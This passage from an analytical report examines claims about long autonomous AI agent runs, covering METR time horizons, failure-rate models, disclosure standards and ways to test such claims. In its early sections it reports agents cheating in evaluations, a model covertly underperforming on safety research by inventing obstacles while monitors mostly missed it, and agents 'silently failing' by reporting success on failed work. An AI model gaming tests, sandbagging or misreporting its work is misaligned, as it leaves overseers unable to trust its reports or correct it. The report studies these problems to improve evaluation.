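Cheating rates differ even more among newer models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan's scenarios differ from SWE-Marathon's tasks, so comparing GPT-5.5's 26.0% with Astra's 0.8% doesn't show how much OpenAI's models have improved.

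Low rates also add up over a long run. Suppose a project has 40 separate jobs and the agent is as likely to cheat on each as in one of Gray Swan's runs. At a rate of 0.8%, the chance of at least one cheat is 27% (1 − 0.992⁴⁰). At 4.1%, it is 81%. Real jobs aren't independent, and most offer less temptation than a test designed to catch cheating, so the true figures may be much lower. But someone checking a finished project should look at every part, because one faked result can be enough to break it.

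### Normal activity, worse work

An agent can also underperform without cheating. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then tested it on matched coding tasks. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were described as research on making AI more capable, but only about 10% when they were described as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

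OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The drop coincided with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks the model would often have been right to refuse openly. It hasn't found the exact cause of the drop.

Hidden tests would have revealed the low score in such a run, but the score alone would have looked like the result of a hard task. OpenAI could recognise the problem only because it could compare the run with the same kind of work described differently. Nothing in its results suggests that Astra holds back on ordinary software, but they do weaken the argument that an agent must have done its best in a claimed long run because its log was full of tool calls and plausible explanations.

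### Is long autonomy mostly unnoticed failure?

Gorman uses the term "silent failing" for an agent that reports success on a job it has failed and carries on. This could make long runs look more common than they should. An agent that notices a failure may stop and ask for help, which ends the turn, while one that doesn't notice will keep working. If so, unnoticed failures would be overrepresented among the longest runs.

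Gorman's main evidence is mutation testing. If a tool plants 200 small faults in a program, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and the tests fail for 130 of them, the tests have missed the other 70. He writes that mutation testing usually reveals a high probability that the code is broken without its owners knowing, but he gives no scores and doesn't say how many projects he means.

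Even with numbers, mutation testing would support a narrower claim, because it measures the tests. A low score shows that the tests could miss a fault, but the program may not have one. SWE-Marathon is better evidence for his claim, since its hidden tests showed directly that most runs had failed.

His description only partly fits his two examples. Cursor's browser matched that description on the day outsiders first tried it. Once repaired, it displayed real pages, but with visible faults. Carlini's C compiler has serious limits, but it can build Linux.

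The Fermat proof contradicts Gorman most clearly. It took eleven days, and Buzzard, who had no stake in Anthropic's success, confirmed that it is correct. Gorman could answer that people gave the agents some direction and that earlier attempts had failed, so this isn't *reliable* autonomy in his sense. The case also supports part of his explanation, because Lean accepted or rejected each proof an agent submitted, so later proofs couldn't build on an undetected failure. Cursor, by contrast, deliberately let small errors through to keep its agents working, and its browser wouldn't compile on the day people tried it.

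## Running time compared with human working time

A program that passes every check may still have been easy to write. METR compares agents by the difficulty of the tasks they can complete, using a measure called the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long a skilled person would need. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, which means the model was estimated to complete about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person that long. People often mistake this figure for running time because it is given in hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review thinks people often misread METR's chart because its measures are complex.

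### From timed people to a horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It now works like this:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of two and eight hours give four hours, not five.
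2. The agent attempts each task six times on its own, up to a limit on tokens and time.
3. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, the agent has to reach a threshold that represents human performance.
4. METR fits a curve to the success rates, using the logarithm of human time.
5. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this formula:

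*p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a logistic regression: ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *β*(ln *h* − ln *t*).

In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) quotes two points on GPT-5's curve: 50% success at 137 minutes and 80% at 25 minutes. At 80%, (25 ÷ 137)^*β* must equal 1/4, so *β* is about 0.815. The formula then gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of success on a task that takes a person ten minutes and a 26% chance on one that takes eight hours. The calculation doesn't use the agent's own running time.

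### How fast the agents work

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, describes the horizon as a measure of how difficult a task is, not how long agents can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They look things up less and often write in one go what a person would write in stages.

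METR leaves out exact running times because they vary greatly with the agent's setup and the company that runs the model. That is reasonable, but it means nobody can convert a time horizon into running time with much confidence. The speed advantage also applies only to successful runs, because an agent that is stuck may continue until it reaches the limit.

This helps explain how Opus 4.5 could have a horizon of nearly five hours when only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand in Anthropic's usage data lasted longer than 42 minutes. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a task of 4 hours 49 minutes in 41 minutes, so even a typical task at the edge of Opus 4.5's ability might take less than 42 minutes. Most users also ask for much smaller jobs, and some interrupt the agent. Readers can't tell from the usage data what Opus 4.5 would have done with harder tasks and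 no interruptions, and METR's tests don't measure how often anyone gave it such tasks.

The opposite mismatch is more awkward for the companies. For three of the models behind well-known long runs, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists horizons far shorter than the runs:

| Model | Reported running time | 50% horizon, in human time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 hours | 1 hour 26 minutes | 44 minutes to 2 hours 24 minutes |
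| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 30 hours | 2 hours 2 minutes | 59 minutes to 4 hours 12 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Over 24 hours | 2 hours 53 minutes | 1 hour 21 minutes to 6 hours 51 minutes |

If Sonnet 4.5 had worked at five times human speed for all 30 hours, it would have done 150 hours of human work. Using GPT-5's value of *β* in the formula, its chance of completing a single task of that size is about 3%. This estimate is rough because METR had no tasks nearly that long, but it makes some explanations of the 30 hours more likely. The agent may have been much slower than five times human speed, perhaps because it spent hours on tests. Anthropic may have picked the best of many attempts, people may have helped, or the job may have consisted of many small tasks.

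### A thousand one-hour problems

METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces. By this rule, solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each take one. METR's example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

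Most long coding runs fall between the debugging example and the maths problems. Alibaba's 35-hour kernel run looks fairly close to the debugging example, because the agent could use each test result to choose its next change. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is closer to the maths problems, because dozens of agents could prove separate theorems in parallel. Planning how those theorems fit together was harder to divide, but the eleven-day running time still doesn't mean that any single agent has an eleven-day horizon.

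Work that splits into independent pieces requires reliability more than a long time horizon. Suppose a 30-hour run consists of 30 such pieces, and the agent must get each one right the first time. It needs a success rate of 97.7% per piece (0.5 to the power 1/30) to have an even chance of completing the run. If reliable tests catch every failure and the scaffold can retry, a 50% success rate is enough, with an average of two attempts per piece, or 60 in all. The agent could therefore finish a very long run even if it performs poorly on tasks longer than one piece.

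That calculation assumes an even chance on every piece, but a 50% horizon describes average success across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying mainly helps with the mixed group. In a project with 30 pieces like these, about ten might never pass. A loop that kept restarting the agent until they passed would run until somebody stopped it, so an agent with a two-hour horizon could run for a very long time.

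### The newest estimates

METR's horizon estimates have grown quickly, and so has their uncertainty. In January 2026, using more tasks, METR re-estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. By March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the model was near the limit of what the test could measure. She reports that it solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

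In May, METR added the stronger Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. On 20 November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but it gives neither a success rate nor a margin of error.

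A working week here is about 40 hours of human work. An agent working at five times human speed would finish it in eight hours, so a headline about "a week's worth of work" could describe a run that lasted one night, or a week if the agent was slow.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Someone who leaves an agent alone usually wants better than a 50% chance of success. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple way to estimate the horizon for higher success rates. His model assumes that the agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task. The minutes are measured in human working time, so six hours spent waiting for a compiler add no risk.

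Under this model, the chance of success is 0.5^(*t* ÷ *h*). Setting that equal to 0.8 gives *t* ÷ *h* = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.322, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% one. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes and the 99% horizon just over four minutes, which is far too short for anyone who plans to leave it running overnight with no way to catch mistakes. Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

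The measured ratios vary. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. That is a ratio of 0.36, which is close to Ord's, but GPT-5's ratio is only 0.18. These ratios are weak tests of the model because METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve instead of estimating them separately.

Later analyses used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, in which the risk can change during a task:

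*p(t) = e^(−(t ÷ s)^κ)*

Here *s* sets the time scale. If *κ* is 1, the risk is constant, as in Ord's model, and if *κ* is below 1, the risk appears to fall as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites fits in which *κ* was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. With those values, the 80% horizon is between 0.15 and 0.28 times the 50% horizon. Ord has accepted the correction, and writes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate.

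Zhao shows that the curve can't support the conclusion that an agent that has survived ten hours is less likely to fail in the eleventh, because the curve also reflects differences between tasks. Suppose the risk of failure is constant within every task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten. Overall success is 72% for one-hour tasks, 41% for four-hour tasks and 29% for eight-hour tasks. Someone who read these as stages of a single task would conclude that the risk was 28% in the first hour and only about 8% an hour between the fourth and the eighth. The risk appears to fall because nearly all the successes on the longer tasks come from the easier half.

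The reading also assumes that the first hour of a 30-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with two open reasoning models, on an artificial task that a program can check step by step. In four experiments, the models did worse on the same opening steps when the whole task was twice as long. The biggest cause seemed to be the longer lists in the longer task's prompt. A large coding project also gives an agent more to read from the start, so something similar could happen there, though the experiments didn't test it.

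### What a horizon adds to a reported run

METR gives the agents no human input during a task, runs six attempts and counts the failures, and has its staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking. Most announcements of long runs leave these things out. The horizon also depends less on the software around the model than running time seems to. When METR moved the same tasks to a different evaluation system, Sonnet 4.5's estimate rose from 122 to 164 minutes and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. Both changes were well within the margins of error.

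The human times are less reliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. Among tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 of 31, and human times in the November update are mostly estimates too. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The people METR timed were also new to each project, so their hours are closer to those of a freelancer on the first day than to those of an engineer who knows the code.

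Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Today's best models are far past that range, so this matters little for them, but it's another reason not to treat the hours as an even scale of autonomy.

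METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Projects that are similarly well specified may go better than a time horizon suggests. Cotra mentions agents that built a browser and a C compiler, which would take a person many weeks or months, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours. Both projects used many agents, so they probably succeeded partly because the work could be divided among them.

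AI agents seem to do worse on ordinary work. OpenAI's October 2026 estimates cover how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without intervention. Fitting METR's curve to those estimates gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, much shorter than the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's staff may have used several models and may sometimes have stepped in when the agent would have succeeded anyway.

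Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at 80% success, where horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The exact factors are doubtful because Naam derived the METR horizons from a separate index of model ability instead of direct measurements. But if the gap is even a quarter as large, a developer who uses METR's horizon to decide how long a job to leave unattended will often come back to unfinished work.

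## What a claim should report, and how to test it

A company that announces a 30-hour run usually has the agent's logs and the project's version history, which readers would need to judge the run, but it rarely publishes any of this evidence.

Researchers leave out a lot too. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their tests. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older benchmarks with fixed questions averaged 0.66. The audit is a small pilot, and nobody knows how high a realistic score would be. It grew out of an attempt to choose between two results, one from an official agent loop and one from a custom loop. It wasn't easy to find out which version of the official loop had been used.

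### Eight things to publish

| What to publish | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| A timestamp for every step | A session that somebody left open for days |
| Fresh input, cached input and output tokens, listed separately | A large total that is mostly rereading |
| Tool time and idle time, with the rule for "idle" | Slow builds, queues and waiting |
| Model, scaffold, versions, settings and stopping rule | A loop that kept restarting the model |
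| Every human input after the start, with its wording | Steering by a person |
| What people prepared beforehand, and how long it took | A specification that had already settled the hard questions |
| The number of attempts, and how the company chose the one it reported | Luck |
| The result on hidden tests | Software that doesn't work |

Timestamps are the most useful item to report because readers can calculate other items from them. For example, if the log shows when each tool started and finished, readers can recalculate the active runtime using a different rule for idle time.

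Token counts can't replace the last item. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) compared the token use of 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains with the code they committed. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use was 39 to 240 times as high in heavy-use weeks as in light ones. Much of the difference may be useful work that never becomes a commit, such as planning, but readers can't tell that from a token total.

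The scaffold entry should include every automatic message. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) prints its messages in full. In the longest tests, whenever an agent stopped, the software sent it a message stating how much of its time was left and asking it to continue. A reader who knew only that the agent had worked for 20 hours might think it had kept going without being prompted.

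*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a similar reporting standard for agents in general, with two useful additions. The first is to report the agent's network access and credentials, which would show who gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the means to buy domain names. The second is to report separately what the agent attempted, what it completed, whether it followed the rules, and what an outside party verified.

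The number of attempts is the hardest item to check, because even a complete log of one run can't show that it was the only one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends registering a reporting plan before an evaluation begins. A company could do the same for a long run by announcing the task, the number of attempts and the tests in advance, and then publishing every result.

SWE-Marathon already covers much of the list. For each run, Desai and colleagues log the exact software environment, the versions of the agent and the test system, every action the agent took, the test result, and separate counts of input, cached and output tokens. They also report all five attempts at each task rather than only the best one. They do not list tool time and idle time separately.

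### The 38-minute kernel

Individuals can publish this kind of record as well. Matt Suiche, in *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, describes how Claude Fable 5 wrote a small operating-system kernel, the core program that manages memory and hardware. It follows the design of the Windows kernel but is in the programming language Rust. The post is in the voice of an AI assistant that calls Suiche "my human", but it has more figures than most company announcements:

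| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Main stretch of work | 13:35 to 14:13 |
| Idle while Suiche was away | About 3.5 hours |
| Second stretch of work | 13 minutes, from 17:46 |
| Output tokens | About 407,000 |
| Fresh input tokens | About 11,000 |
| Cached input tokens | About 27.5 million |
| Tool calls | 110 |
| Code | About 5,100 lines in 27 files |

These figures show that the agent worked for about 51 minutes in a session of about four and a half hours. Suiche could have announced only the longer figure without saying anything false.

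In *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, Suiche also uses the figures to answer a sceptic who asked how a model could write, compile and start a kernel often enough in 38 minutes. Suiche replies that the agent hardly needed to repeat that cycle because it tested the riskiest parts with ordinary programs that run in seconds. It found two bugs that way and first started the kernel at about the 35-minute mark. The kernel takes about eight seconds to start, and it passed all 14 of its built-in tests.

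Some of Suiche's numbers don't fit together well. He counts 197 "assistant turns", but this is the sum of 110 tool calls, 28 pieces of commentary and 59 blocks of hidden reasoning, so he is counting log entries. If a turn means the work done between human inputs, there were probably very few. At 11 tokens a line, the 5,100 lines of finished code account for only about 56,000 of the 407,000 output tokens, although Suiche writes that almost all of the output was code. Most of the rest was probably reasoning, which he couldn't read because all 59 blocks came back empty.

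The speed is also odd. Writing 407,000 tokens in 51 minutes requires 133 tokens a second, even if the tools took no time, which is nearly twice the 70 that would be normal for a coding agent. Suiche may have had unusually fast service, or the total may count some replies twice. Readers can't find out which, because the posts summarise the transcript without reproducing it. A reader who had only the "38 minutes" figure couldn't have noticed the problem.

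The account is good evidence that Fable 5 can, in well under an hour, produce a small kernel that starts, but not that the kernel is correct. The model wrote the tests itself, and Suiche acknowledges that nobody had fuzzed the code (fed it large amounts of random input) or model-checked it (had a program explore its possible states systematically). Over the next eight days the kernel gained the ability to load real Windows drivers and run a few of Microsoft's own programs, which is a tougher test. But by then Claude Opus 4.8 had made about 1,290 edits, so those results can't be attributed to the 38 minutes of work alone.

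Suiche doesn't give the number of attempts, but he does disclose that he edited the goal. It originally asked for a "modern, secure" kernel, and he deleted "secure" when he switched to Fable 5, whose safety filters screen for cybersecurity work. He hadn't encountered a refusal, so it's unclear whether the change mattered.

### What a single run can prove

One verified success proves that a model and scaffold can do a job. It says very little about how often they will. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the runs are independent. The chance of five successes in five runs is *p*⁵. The one-sided 95% lower bound on *p* is the value at which such a streak would happen only 5% of the time:

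*p⁵ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.549*

Five perfect runs are therefore compatible with a success rate of only about 55%. The true rate may well be much higher, but five runs can't establish that. The same calculation for other streaks gives:

| Successes without a failure | Lower bound on the success rate | Total time at 30 hours a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30 hours |
| 3 | 37% | 90 hours |
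| 5 | 55% | 150 hours |
| 10 | 74% | 300 hours |
| 29 | 90% | 870 hours |
| 59 | 95% | 1,770 hours |

A single failure is costly. With four successes in five runs, the bound falls to about 34%.

The usual error bar is misleading for so few runs. Desai and colleagues use the standard formula √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of runs. It gives a sensible 4.6 percentage points for a 30% success rate over 100 runs, but zero for five successes in five runs, even though five runs can't show that the agent never fails.

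The bound also applies only to the kind of task tested. Five successes on one chat application don't show that the agent can build a compiler. If a company chose its five successes from 20 runs, the calculation is invalid, because it assumes that the runs weren't selected by their results.

### A controlled test

Repeating a run shows how reliable it is but not why it lasted so long. To find out why, an evaluator has to use the same budget in different ways. Lyu, Yin and Zhang came close to doing this with three hard programs from ProgramBench. They took code that a single Codex agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours and continued from it in three ways: the agent resumed its old conversation, a new agent with an empty conversation took over every three hours, or a new agent directed several others. They saved a copy of the code every ten minutes and scored it on hidden tests.

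With both models tested, the fresh sessions were ahead of the resumed ones over the first hour on all three programs, but in five of the six comparisons the two ended close together. In the sixth, the resumed agent spent its first hour on the one open item in its notes and had passed no further tests six hours later, while fresh agents reread the manual and gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour. Teams of agents improved sooner but cost more, and at equal cost they did no better than the fresh sessions.

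A fuller test would start from the beginning and compare scaffolds as well. It could work like this:

1. Choose three large programs with hundreds of hidden tests each. Fix the specification, the visible tests and the starting files before any run begins.
2. Give every run or group of runs $250 worth of tokens at list price.
3. Spend the money in three ways. One agent works in a single long conversation, with compaction. Ten agents work one after another for $25 each, starting with an empty conversation but keeping the files. Ten more work in parallel for $25 each, all from the original files and without sharing anything.
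4. Do this with two models in each of two scaffolds, and repeat everything five times.
5. Let nobody intervene except to restore a lost connection, and log each time that happens.
6. Save a copy every ten minutes and score all the copies on the hidden tests afterwards.

The evaluator should pick the best program from the parallel runs using only the visible tests. Using the hidden tests to choose would give those runs an advantage that ordinary users don't have.

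The budget has to be in tokens because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, several agents can use far more computation than one in the same number of hours. But a plain total would count too heavily against the long conversation, which rereads more text at each step. Weighting tokens by price largely corrects this. At the prices Lyu, Yin and Zhang used for GPT-5.6 Sol, one output token costs as much as 50 cached ones.

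Agents that stop early would spoil the comparison. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks, ended because the agent chose to stop, typically after about a third of the available time. The two models that stopped earliest gained the least for the time they were allowed but the most for the time they worked. When an agent stops early, the evaluator should therefore send a fixed message telling it to continue, log the message, and report both the time allowed and the time used.

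The tasks also need to be easy enough that an agent can get something working for $25. In the robot-programming tests in *SEAR*, only GPT-5.6 Sol typically succeeded within a short attempt. One long session scored 2.9 points higher than the best of three short ones for that model, and 14.5 to 31.9 points higher for the other four.

The gap between the long run and the parallel runs splits into two parts:

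*Long − parallel = (long − fresh sessions) + (fresh sessions − parallel)*

The first bracket is the value of keeping the conversation, and the second is mostly the value of keeping the files. If the long run scored 60, the fresh sessions 58 and the parallel runs 45, the conversation would be worth 2 points and the files 13. The results would bear on each explanation as follows:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
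|---|---|
| The model can stay on track for many hours | The long run beats the fresh sessions, keeps improving late, and does so in both scaffolds |
| Restarts and saved files do most of the work | The fresh sessions match the long run, and both beat the parallel runs |
| More tries make a success likelier | The parallel runs do as well as the other two |
| The scaffold matters more than the model | Both models do well in one scaffold and badly in the other |
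| The agent is slow or repeats itself | Hours and tokens rise while the score stays flat |
| People made the difference | An extra set of runs with a developer's guidance does much better than the unattended ones |

The plan has 2 models × 2 scaffolds × 3 ways of spending the money × 3 programs × 5 repeats = 180 entries, and costs $45,000. Even then, its precision is limited. Lyu, Yin and Zhang found that two runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 6. For one model in one scaffold, each way of spending the money would have 15 results, so a difference of less than about 4.4 points between two of them could easily be chance. Pooling all four combinations of model and scaffold lowers that to about 2.2. The 7-point figure comes from runs that mostly lasted under an hour, and longer runs may vary more.

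The existing evidence suggests that saved files would matter more than an unbroken conversation. In Lyu, Yin and Zhang's tests, fresh sessions on existing code did about as well as resumed ones. But when Zheng and colleagues took time from a run that was still working and gave it to a new run starting from scratch, the score fell by 5 to 6 points. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the full test could come out differently.

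### Three claims, graded

Readers can also use the list to grade claims that companies have already made. Of the three cases graded here, Anthropic's claim of 30 hours for Sonnet 4.5 has little documentation. The other two are better-documented runs, Choi's 25 hours with Codex and Carlini's two weeks on a C compiler, included because no row of the opening table has an exact token total or an outside check. Each item on the list earns one point for full disclosure and half a point for partial disclosure.

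| Item | Sonnet 4.5, over 30 hours | Choi, about 25 hours | Carlini, two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | None: 0 | None in the article: 0 | Public version history: ½ |
| Tokens | None: 0 | One total, not split in the text: ½ | Input and output, cached input not separate: ½ |
| Tool and idle time | None: 0 | None: 0 | None: 0 |
| Scaffold and version | None: 0 | Codex, model and reasoning level, but no Codex version: ½ | Loop script and model, but no Claude Code version: ½ |
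| Interventions | "Minimal oversight", in Nolan: 0 | "Uninterrupted", with no log: ½ | Describes changes to the tests, with no full list: ½ |
| Preparation | None: 0 | Describes the specification, plan and instructions: 1 | Describes the specification and tests: 1 |
| Attempts | None: 0 | None: 0 | Describes earlier models' attempts, with no count for Opus 4.6: ½ |
| Hidden tests | None: 0 | None: 0 | Public code and an outside expert's review, but no hidden tests: ½ |
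| **Total out of 8** | **0** | **2½** | **4** |

The totals are rough because the items aren't equally important and another reader might award a few half points differently, but the order is unlikely to change.

The Sonnet 4.5 claim could still be true despite its score of zero. Anthropic may have an excellent log of a run completed without human intervention. But a reader can't tell that run from one in which the agent waited overnight for a password, so the claim shows little more than that a run lasted over 30 hours.

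Choi gives enough detail for another developer to try something similar, and links to the project's files. The most useful addition would be a breakdown of the 13 million tokens, which would take little effort and would show how much the agent wrote. Someone else could also write hidden tests for the design tool from Choi's specification.

Carlini did the most to let others check the result. Anyone can download the compiler and try it on a new C program. Chris Lattner has reviewed the code, as Willison noted in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), but a code review can't confirm how the agents worked. A dated list of Carlini's changes to the scaffold would help most with that, because readers could see whether progress resumed only after a person had fixed something.

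### The costs of disclosure

A company may want to keep some of this private because the code belongs to a customer, or because an agent's log can contain passwords, file names and pieces of the program. But it can publish timestamps, token counts and the number of human messages without revealing any code, much as Zhu and colleagues did with their own logs. It could also repeat the test on an open-source project.

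Suiche couldn't publish his agent's hidden reasoning because Anthropic never gave it to him. Providers could still report the number of reasoning tokens without showing the text, and that number would help explain where the time went.

Expense is a good reason not to run a test 59 times, but it doesn't justify withholding the log of a completed run. Desai and colleagues report that a single long attempt can cost hundreds of dollars and that all 1,300 attempts together cost tens of thousands. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes 2,124 runs that cost $20,780 in total. The study used only a quarter of the tasks in each long benchmark because one pass through all of LoopsBench would have cost $11,354.

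Saved runs can make some experiments possible with almost no new computation. Zheng and colleagues tested rules for stopping and restarting agents without running any agent again. To find the result of stopping a run after five hours, they used its score at that point. To simulate a restart, they switched to another recorded run by the same model on the same task. In these simulations, restarting an agent whenever it quit added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE, within the same time limit. The method can't test fresh sessions that keep the earlier files, because nobody recorded such runs.

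If a company releases only the finished project, outsiders can still learn a little about how it was made. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents often leave their names on commits and branches. Some projects also contain a settings file that lists what the agent could do without asking a person. These traces are incomplete, and users can change some of the settings that control whether the agent's name appears.

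An outside evaluator can avoid the problem of private code by choosing the task. Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.7 rebuild gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, as part of its MirrorCode benchmark. The agent had no internet access and never saw the final tests. It succeeded in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI thinks the same job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The model may still have seen the original program in its training data, so contamination remains a doubt.

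Auditors could also inspect a company's own long runs under a confidentiality agreement, reading the private messages, confirming the number of attempts and publishing only their findings. But such agreements can limit auditors' independence. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model behind OpenAI's 24-hour claim, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report, as METR disclosed at the top of it. An auditor of a record run would need the right to publish an unfavourable result and access to the failed attempts as well as the successful one.
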